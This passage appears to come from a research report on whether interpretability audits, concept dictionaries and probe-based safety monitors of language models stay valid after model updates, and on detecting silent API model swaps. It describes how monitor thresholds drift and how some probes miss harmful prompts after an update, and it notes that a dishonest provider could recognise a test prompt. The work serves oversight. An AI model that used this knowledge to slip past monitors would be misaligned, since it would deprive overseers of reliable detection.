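This method needs log probabilities, which most interfaces don't return. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned them. Providers can also obstruct the test. Within an hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out the test's one-token request there. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test's prompt, the letter "x", and answer it from the old model.

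In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a way to detect changes using only the text of the replies. It depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At the lowest temperature, a model should always pick its top-scoring token. But some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, leave two tokens almost exactly tied for first place, so the answer varies between requests. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and one of the answers then stops appearing.

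A small change to two nearly tied tokens is easier to detect at a low temperature. If the tokens' scores differ by g, the model picks the higher-scoring one e^(g/T) times as often as the other, where T is the temperature. Suppose an update turns an exact tie into a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to confirm the change. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so a handful of answers is enough.

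Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and fluctuations in real systems make them common. To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then sample each of these prompts 50 times as a baseline. To check for a change later, they send five of them three times each. If each of the five had two equally likely answers, an unchanged model would give the same answer all three times on every prompt in only about one check in a thousand.

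On altered open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The researchers later found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's name to a different 14-billion-parameter model. This confirms that the method can catch a real substitution, although the company had disclosed this one.

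Neither technique works in its published form on some of the most capable models, for which an interpretability audit probably matters most. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and log probabilities from requests unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature.

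Testers can still compare ordinary text from such models. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests, convert the replies into vectors of numbers, and use a permutation test to compare them with an earlier set. When they changed a model on their own server, the system detected a new version, a different precision or new serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

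### What a test result can establish

Leshin and colleagues' system also flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts open-weight models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but nothing in the account suggests that the weights had changed. These tests generally show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. Infrastructure changes can still be important to users. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

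If a test compares a service only with its own past, a steady result does not show that the baseline was the audited model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that compares the service with a reference copy whose weights the tester holds. The test is also designed to handle a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a third of audited endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models deviated from the reference weights, so a mismatched baseline is a realistic concern. Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, but an interpretability auditor with access to the weights could record reference answers during the audit, and outsiders could later compare the public service's answers with those.

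Some changes to a model's internals may not show in its answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest and harmful requests looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. But readings of its activations moved steadily as the harmful share grew. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily too.

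Kaplan studied deliberate training of two small models, so the result may not carry over to a company's update of a frontier model. If it does, outsiders would have trouble noticing, because developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. One-token tests, where the interface permits them, might still reveal that the weights had changed, but they wouldn't reveal the harmful tendency.

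Kaplan also argues that testers should report the smallest shift they could have detected. They would first compare two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much difference noise alone produces. If they then find no change, they can state how large a change the test could have missed.

### A bias audit repeated a year later

The most direct way to find out whether a change matters is to measure the property of interest again. Facchini did this for bias in investment decisions, with 248,400 API calls over 13 months. In each call, a model read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied to signal gender, origin and elite education.

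A year after the first round, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way. This was gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated snapshot that should not change. Facchini sent it 5,400 requests on 14 September 2025 and another 5,400 with the same prompts on 14 September 2026.

The results differed. Facchini measured each of nine effects as the difference between two groups' average investments, divided by the overall spread of the amounts. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 over those with white American names in 2025 and none in 2026. A joint test of all nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005, so chance variation among the requests and names is unlikely to explain the change in the overall pattern.

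The evidence about any single effect is weaker. Testing nine independent effects at the 5% level gives a 37% chance of at least one false positive, so Facchini applied a correction and required stronger evidence for each. The requests also used only 36 names, three for each combination of gender and origin, so a few unusual names could produce a difference between groups. In the strictest analysis, which allowed for both problems, no single effect changed significantly. The smallest p-value was 0.131, for French names. An auditor could therefore say that the old bias profile no longer fitted, but could not say with confidence which part had changed.

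Facchini repeated the September 2026 test five weeks later and found no significant difference, which makes ordinary fluctuation a less likely explanation for the change over the year. But one repetition can't establish how much an unchanged service varies. In another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, the elite advantage moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. Facchini also settled on the final hypothesis after collecting both years' data, and the 2025 records don't include the model name that the API returned. The p-value of 0.005 therefore somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence.

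Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI replaced the weights or changed only how it served them, so the result doesn't show whether an interpretability audit of the snapshot would also have become invalid.

### Properties of one model and of a class

Facchini's theory of "evidence anchoring" holds that an audit's lasting value depends on whether the audited property belongs to a single model or a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation relying on the audit controls changes to the model.

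The preference for elite founders seems to be common to a class of models. It appeared in all 16 full runs on the original pitch, which covered ten models from five companies. In a later test of six models on six pitches, it was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini attributes this to the companies training their models on similar data, which reflect investors' past preference for elite degrees. A claim that such models tend to favour these founders would have remained true as individual models were replaced.

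The size and form of the bias differed between models. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more on average, while its successor gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the average amounts would have missed this increase and concluded that the bias had shrunk.

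A claim about one model can be exact, but it may stop being true whenever the provider changes that model. Testing many models can support a claim about the whole class that remains true after an update, though that claim is less precise. Facchini proposes either auditing successive models as a class or requiring providers to keep fixed versions stable and identify which version produced each response.

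Interpretability audits can produce claims about a class of models or about a single model. For example, recent Claude models as a class could often recognise tests, but the direction that a probe reads is only known to apply to the model it was found in until someone checks it on another.

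## Does a concept dictionary built on one version still describe the next?

When a company releases a new version of a model, an auditor can apply the old dictionary of features to it or train a new one. Reusing the old dictionary takes less work and keeps the existing labels. But the old features may no longer reconstruct the new model's activations well, or they may still do so while their labels have become wrong. Reconstruction error, a standard measurement, reveals poor reconstruction but can miss wrong labels.

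### How an SAE rebuilds activations

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a model's activations into feature values, and a decoder, which turns the feature values back into activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, then

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The SAE learns the matrices W and the constants b in training. The function σ sets most of the feature values in f to zero. In a common design called TopK, it keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction ĥ is a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its value, plus a constant. Training minimises the loss

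L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on f).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by α, discourages the SAE from using many features at once. TopK SAEs don't need the second term because k already limits the number of features. Nothing in the loss depends on the human concepts that researchers later use as labels.

Researchers usually score an SAE by its unexplained variance, which is the sum of its squared errors over many tokens divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their average. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does only as well as always outputting the average activation. Explained variance is 1 minus this figure, so it is negative if the SAE does worse than the average.

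The toy model that decides whether to delete files shows both kinds of failure. Its activations (a, b) are (1, 1) for a deletion without permission, (0, 1) for a permitted deletion and (0, 0) for any other request. Two features reconstruct these activations exactly. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 1) and the value a. Feature 2 has the direction (0, 1) and the value max(0, b − a). At most one feature is active on any request, and an auditor would label them "deletion without permission" and "permitted deletion".

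Suppose an update swaps a and b, as before. A permitted deletion now produces (1, 0). The old encoder activates feature 1, and the decoder returns (1, 1). If the three kinds of request are equally common, unexplained variance rises from 0 to 75%, which is a clear warning.

Suppose post-training instead makes the original model more cautious by changing the weight on permission from −1 to 0. Every deletion now produces (1, 1), and the model refuses them all. Feature 1 still has the same direction and the reconstruction is still perfect, but the feature now activates on permitted deletions too. The model no longer distinguishes authorised deletions from unauthorised ones, so an auditor who trusted the old label would wrongly conclude that unauthorised requests had surged.

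The old audit's claim that the model recognises when it lacks permission is now false, but its claim that feature 1 makes the model less willing to delete files is still true. More of an audit would stay valid after an update if auditors recorded a feature's direction, the inputs that activate it and its effect on behaviour separately, because an update can change one without changing the others.

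### Dictionaries after fine-tuning

An early test of dictionary transfer in July 2024 used pairs of base models, which are only pretrained, and chat models, which are also post-trained. The researchers replaced activations in the middle of Mistral-7B's chat model with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how well the model still predicted text. On their scale, 100% matches the intact model's performance and 0% matches its performance with those activations set to zero. The base model's SAE scored 98.85%, and the chat model's own SAE scored 99.01%.

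This scale makes reconstruction errors look small, because setting a whole layer to zero does enormous damage. Unexplained variance was 39% for the base SAE and 31% for the chat SAE. Both sets of figures exclude extremely large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, which the transferred SAE could not reconstruct. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where post-training had changed the weights unusually far.

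*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on six models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, at three depths in each base model. Switching from web text to chat transcripts raised unexplained variance by about 5% even in the base models, and switching to the chat models' activations added another 2–3%. Most of the total 7–8% loss in reconstruction therefore came from the new text rather than the new weights. Reconstruction barely worsened for the Qwen dictionaries, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. The transferred SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. The chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data, so this may understate the loss from reusing an old dictionary.

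The largest of these models has 9 billion parameters (individual weights), while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion and frontier models are probably larger. Frontier developers also rely more on reinforcement learning than the developers of these chat models did. For both reasons, 7–8% is not a safe estimate for a frontier model.

### When features drift

A dictionary can reconstruct two models' activations well even if different features are active in each. To check for this, Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through each base model and its chat version, and kept the roughly 13–17% of tokens on which the two sets of activations pointed in clearly different directions. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, that means the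 two models had only about 18 to 67 in common.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, and adds few new ones. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. On the diverging tokens, the SAE's squared error was 30–70% as large as the squared difference between the two models, so a new concept could easily be in the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. The overlap figure also doesn't account for how strongly features activate, so a weak feature that narrowly misses the top 100 counts as much as a strong one that disappears.

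Their case study of refusal is more convincing because it includes interventions. In Gemma-2-2B, they listed the 64 features whose response to harmful requests most exceeded their response to harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only five features appeared on both lists. From each list they built an approximation of the direction that controls refusal, and removed it from the chat model's activations while the model answered 100 harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's. When they instead added the approximations on harmless requests, the model refused about half the time with the chat features and less than 5% of the time with the base features.

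An auditor who compiled the list on the base model and kept using it after post-training would have been watching mostly the wrong features. Removing those features had only a weak effect, so the auditor might also have concluded that refusal had little to do with recognising harm.

Some of the mismatch may come from the prompts, which had the usual chat formatting for the chat model but not for the base model. Even the chat model's 64 features captured only about a quarter of the refusal direction, so it is unclear whether post-training also created something new. The step from a base model to a chat model is also larger than most product updates, so features may drift less between two late snapshots, although Anthropic saw their effects change even within the post-training of Mythos Preview.

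An auditor can measure drift by running the same text through both versions and applying the same frozen SAE to each. *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines a feature's mean drift as the average size of the change in its value. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) similarly uses a frozen SAE on Gemma 3 1B to identify which features fine-tuning disrupts on each of four tasks. It argues that any change in the feature values must come from the model, since the SAE is unchanged. That is correct, but the update may only have rearranged the model's activations. In the swapped toy model, feature 1 would show a large drift on permitted deletions even though the model had the same information and behaved identically.

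### Repeated updates and refitted dictionaries

Small mismatches can build up over a series of updates. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B five times, each time only on text that the previous version had generated. They also gave a parallel series of models the same amount of training on real text. In Pythia, the original dictionary performed worse on the self-trained models than on the parallel series, and the gap grew with each round. In Gemma, the effect varied by layer and was largest in the late layers.

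Fine-tuning the dictionary on each new version largely restored its reconstruction, but in Pythia it did not restore the usefulness of individual features. When the researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the feature values, those that used all the features recovered, but those limited to the best few still did worse than in the parallel series. The information was still in the model but had spread over more features.

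Gupte and colleagues explain mathematically how a refitted dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately again without recovering the original features. Suppose that the values x and y originally stood for deception and fiction. A refitted dictionary could use (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 instead, with matching directions, and rebuild exactly the same activations. An auditor who read both values could still work out x and y, but neither value alone would stand for deception. The proof covers a simplified autoencoder with no limit on the number of active features. A real SAE has such a limit, which discourages some mixtures, so the proof shows only that the original features can be lost this way. In Gemma, the results varied by layer and by measure.

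After five rounds of training in this experiment, Pythia's perplexity on real text (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token) was 2.13 times that of its counterpart. An ordinary product update should do less damage, but an auditor who refits a dictionary still cannot rely on a low reconstruction error and has to check the labels again.

### Compressed models

Companies also make models cheaper to run by changing their weights without further training. One method is pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and its effect on a dictionary depends heavily on which weights are removed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports tests of Google's published SAEs on pruned Gemma models. One pruning method, Wanda, chooses weights by their size and by the strength of the activations they multiply. Removing half the weights of Gemma 3 1B this way raised the SAE's unexplained variance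 from 1.1% to 2.4%. Removing the smallest half of the weights instead raised it to 7.7% and cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B left 27% of the variance unexplained even before pruning, and removing the smallest half of that model's weights raised this to 53%.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared the original SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with new ones trained after the pruning method Wanda had removed half the model's weights. In the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. The gap was wider in the output of the feed-forward blocks, which are part of each layer. There, the original SAE explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%.

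The new SAE for the feed-forward output had better reconstruction, but the original was better at separating concepts. One test checks whether changing a feature can alter one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without altering the others. On this test, the original SAE scored 0.55 and the new one 0.19. Gupte and colleagues left quantization, which hosting companies also use, to future work.

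### Two dictionaries for one model

Training a new dictionary for each version creates a different problem, because some features will change even if the model does not. An SAE starts training from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs by their encoder directions and again by their decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings agreed and the paired directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular).

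Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, both trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these features were interpretable. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations that had no close match in another SAE. So if a new dictionary lacks a feature for deception, an auditor cannot infer that the model has lost the concept.

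In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and used a looser rule, matching features by decoder direction alone. About half the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of activation space in each run, as if each SAE had divided it differently. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

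Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. An automatic labelling system could still produce plausible descriptions of the features, but few features recurred across seeds. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real, and recurrence is a useful second check.

An auditor could check an update by training two dictionaries on the old version with different seeds, and a third on the new version. If the third differs from the first two no more than they differ from each other, the comparison gives no evidence that the model has changed. Starting the new dictionary from an old one would avoid much of the randomness between seeds, but the new one might then inherit the old one's gaps.

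### Models pretrained afresh

A major release may be built on a newly pretrained model that inherits no weights from its predecessor. An old dictionary can then fail completely, even if the two models have the same design. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied an SAE from one Pythia-70m model to eight others pretrained from different random seeds. Average explained variance ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 across layers and was negative in most of them.

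McCann then ran the same text through two models at a time and calculated the rotation that best lined up their activations. (In the swapped toy model, the equivalent step is to swap the activations back.) After this correction, the old SAE explained 85–99% of the variance without retraining.

McCann's LessWrong post of May 2026, *Features of SAEs are universal*, presents the reconstruction scores as evidence that separately trained models learn the same features in rotated form. The scores alone cannot establish that, because in a much smaller model that McCann also studied, random noise with the same average and covariance as real activations scored 0.94–0.98. A more direct test is whether a feature activates on the same tokens in both models. The average correlation was close to zero before the rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer, so an auditor could not simply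 reuse one model's labels for the other.

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each model, and the SAEs' decoder directions matched closely before any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9. This is puzzling because if the models' activations differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, matching features should have pointed in almost perpendicular directions. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random numbers and kept some of that resemblance. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed inflated the agreement in earlier work on Google's SAEs.

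McCann also compared an early snapshot with the final one from a single pretraining run. Explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. McCann calls this the most dubious part of the work because it covers one layer of one model. The two snapshots also span nearly all of pretraining, so the result can't be used to predict what a round of post-training would do. The model, Pythia-70m, has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the largest model in Galichin and colleagues' study, and McCann notes that the rotation explanation has not been tested above 10 billion parameters.

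### Carrying a dictionary over

A rotation can only connect models with the same number of activations at a layer. An affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix P and adds a constant c, can also connect models of different widths. Researchers call this model stitching. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted one map from a small model to a larger one and another in the opposite direction, using the activations both models produced on the same text.

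To use the small model's SAE on the larger model, they convert the larger model's activations into the small model's form, apply the SAE, and convert the result back. Because the maps are affine, these steps amount to a new SAE with the weights

W_enc′ = W_enc P_down, b_enc′ = W_enc c_down + b_enc

W_dec′ = P_up W_dec, b_dec′ = P_up b_dec + c_up.

The transferred SAE is clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, but it is a good starting point for further training. When Chen and colleagues moved an SAE from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m and continued training, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch. That figure includes the computation used to fit the maps, though for small dictionaries fitting them takes more computation than the transfer saves. Transferring an SAE between two versions of the same model may take even less.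 In the 2024 experiment on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million tokens of text brought it close to a chat SAE trained on 800 million.

Chen and colleagues found that features responding to the structure of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently between models, whereas features responding to its content, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either well or badly. Deception and evasion are matters of content, so an auditor would have to test the relevant features one by one. Chen and colleagues worked only with models from the same family, the largest of which had 9 billion parameters.

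Another way to avoid starting again is to train one dictionary for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same features. In half of the training steps, the four models jointly determine which features are active. In the other half, one model picked at random determines them for all four, so that the dictionary will later work on a single model. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did.

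Ognev and colleagues add another model by training only a new encoder and decoder, leaving the features and their labels fixed. Auditors could use such a dictionary to describe successive releases in the same terms. However, a fixed set of features has no entry for a concept that first appears in the new model. A higher reconstruction error might show that something was missing, but not what. This is one reason researchers also train crosscoders, which are dictionaries learned jointly from the old and new versions.

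## Do detectors trained on one version still work on the next?

A dictionary covers thousands of concepts, while a probe detects only one, such as whether a request is harmful. A probe can therefore be reused after an update if just one direction in the activations keeps its meaning. Probes also take little enough compute to run on every request, and Google uses them to catch misuse of Gemini. If an update breaks a probe used this way, a safeguard fails along with the audit finding.

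### How a probe turns activations into an alarm

To train a linear probe, researchers collect prompts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, and record the model's activations for each prompt at one layer. A standard method called logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and an offset b that separate the two groups as well as possible. For a new prompt with activations x,

score = w·x + b,

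where w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. (These weights belong to the probe and are separate from the model's own.) A higher score means that the activations resemble those of the harmful examples more closely.

In the toy model that decides whether to delete files, a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5 scores a deletion without permission 0.5 and every other request −0.5. If an update swaps a and b, a permitted deletion also scores 0.5, so the probe no longer separates permitted deletions from unpermitted ones.

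The probe raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The default is zero, the score at which logistic regression estimates a 50% chance of harm. Companies often choose a threshold that limits false alarms to, say, 1% of harmless prompts instead. Researchers mostly report AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if an update raised every score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same even though many more harmless prompts might set off the alarm.

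### A rotated direction and a probe that still works

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. The successors were the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

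The 450 training prompts came from XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" is safe). Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt that were not in its training data. For each model, he also calculated a "safety direction", the average activations for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones, and measured how far it had rotated in each successor.

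| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled model: AUC change | Rotation | Chat model: AUC change | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

Distillation rotated the safety direction by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC hardly changed, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Tsatsos also built 38 other directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts.

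Simple geometry predicts a larger loss. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves with the same spread, then AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between their averages in units of that spread and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If the two groups form round clouds in activation space and the line between their centres turns by an angle θ, the distance between the centres along the old direction shrinks to cos θ of its full length. For 35° that is 0.82, so the old probe's d′ should fall by 18%.

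A new probe trained on the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an AUC of 0.881, equivalent to a d′ of 1.67. Losing 18% of that separation would leave a d′ of 1.37 and an AUC of 0.83. The old probe scored 0.875, so it kept about 98% of the separation. In the other three distilled models it kept 88%, 92% and 95%, each time more than expected from the angle.

This is probably because a probe's score depends only on movement along its direction, w. Suppose the two groups' centres are 1 apart along w, and an update also moves them 0.7 apart along a perpendicular direction. The line between the centres turns by 35°, but the old probe separates the groups exactly as well as before. A new probe could use the extra 0.7 and do better. If the prompts vary equally in both directions, the old probe achieves 82% of the new one's separation, as the formula predicts. If they vary three times as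 much along the second direction, the extra distance barely helps any probe, and the old one achieves 97%.

Tsatsos treats this explanation as exploratory. It is based on four models, and the share kept in the chat models was sometimes above and sometimes below the prediction. The AUC figures are also consistent with small losses. The true change for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B could be as bad as −0.045, even using margins of error that Tsatsos considers too narrow.

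A larger concern is what the probes had learned to detect. On a second set of prompts, from a benchmark called OR-Bench, AUC again changed little after the updates (−0.015 to +0.053). But the probes were much weaker on these prompts even on the base models, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, and a classifier that used only the text of the prompts reached 0.64. False alarms also increased, despite the stable AUC. At the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models.

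### Steady rankings, shifting thresholds

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts on the old version of a model, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new version. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The worst case was the update from Mistral-7B's base model to its chat model, where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUC fell by only 0.006. Four of the other updates replaced one chat release with the next, which is closest to what happens when a company updates a product.

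| Update | False alarms, relative to the old version | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, 8B Instruct | 2.3 times | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, 7B Instruct | 1.0 times | 74% to 70% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Phi-3 to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 times | 73% to 74% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

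The Mistral result is the most worrying for safety, because the probe missed far more harmful prompts after the update and no user would have complained about false alarms. An auditor who looked only at AUC would have passed all four updates. In the Llama and Qwen cases, the default system text changed along with the weights, so their effects can't be separated.

A detector's threshold is sensitive to updates because it sits far out in the tail of the scores for harmless prompts. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of harmless prompts cross lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation leaves the threshold only 1.33 above the new average, so 9% of harmless prompts cross it. Real updates also change the spread. Shire and Kim predicted in advance that the average and spread together would account for most of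 the changes in the false-alarm rate. In 57 of 63 tests, the change calculated from these two numbers was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change.

The repair takes little work. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and moved the threshold so that it again flagged the top 1%. In all nine tests where they report this repair, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%, close to the 1% target. The stored prompts have to come from the same kind of traffic as the ones that set the original threshold. Resetting the threshold also may not restore the old detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the probe detected 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset.

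### Which updates are mild and which are risky

Some updates damage the ranking too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. There were 2,520 cases, counting every combination of model, property, depth and training run. After quantization, between 1% and 3% of cases lost at least 0.05 AUC, and none fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. After fine-tuning with LoRA or a variant of it, 43% to 54% lost that much, and about one in seven became unusable.

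Quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs and seems to leave its activations mostly unchanged too, while fine-tuning isn't constrained to preserve either. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found the same difference between quantization and fine-tuning when they trained models to refuse harmful requests. They reduced the loss in detector performance after fine-tuning by describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs instead of by its raw activations.

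How well a probe works after an update depends as much on the property it detects as on the update. In Duan's tests, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the cases for private information, 36% for harmfulness and 8% for refusal. Fine-tuning on privacy did the most damage to the privacy probes, but training on a probe's own subject does not always break it. Safety fine-tuning left the refusal probes fairly stable.

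Surprisingly, small LoRA updates harmed detectors more in Duan's study than distillation on 800,000 examples did in Tsatsos's. The choice of layers may partly explain this. Tsatsos chose the layer where the safety direction best separated prompts in the base model, whereas Duan included results from six fixed layers, and the failures clustered at particular combinations of layer and property. But Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a model with LoRA and saw a median AUC loss of about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037, and they could not explain the difference.

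In their fine-tuning experiment, safety data pushed the false-alarm rate much further from its target than general instruction data did for the same amount of training. The error was five to seven times as large on a logarithmic scale, and it was greatest after 25 training steps, not after 400. An auditor therefore can't assume that a brief safety patch is harmless to a safety probe.

Later stages of post-training usually have less effect than the first. In Shire and Kim's tests, false alarms rose almost sixfold after the OLMo-2 base model was trained to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), although the prompt format changed at the same time. In four later steps of preference training and reinforcement learning on the OLMo-2 and Tulu 3 models, the false-alarm rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier level. They also describe an anonymous study, still under review,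 in which updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model did.

Reinforcement learning can leave a probe's performance almost unchanged or reduce it substantially. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained from a base by reinforcement learning alone had hardly changed internally, and AUC changed by at most 0.002. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a version of OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning on code. They used a probe to identify which item in a prompt belonged with which name. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each step fell only to 79%. About half the loss therefore came from the old probe no longer fitting the model.

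The same training can affect a probe's performance much more on one model than on another. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on invented documents that described a new behaviour, which also made the models more inclined to treat fictional companies and people as real. The AUC of a probe fitted before the training to tell real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B but only to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the fall on Qwen may reflect a real change in what the model represents as true, in which case the probe was working correctly.

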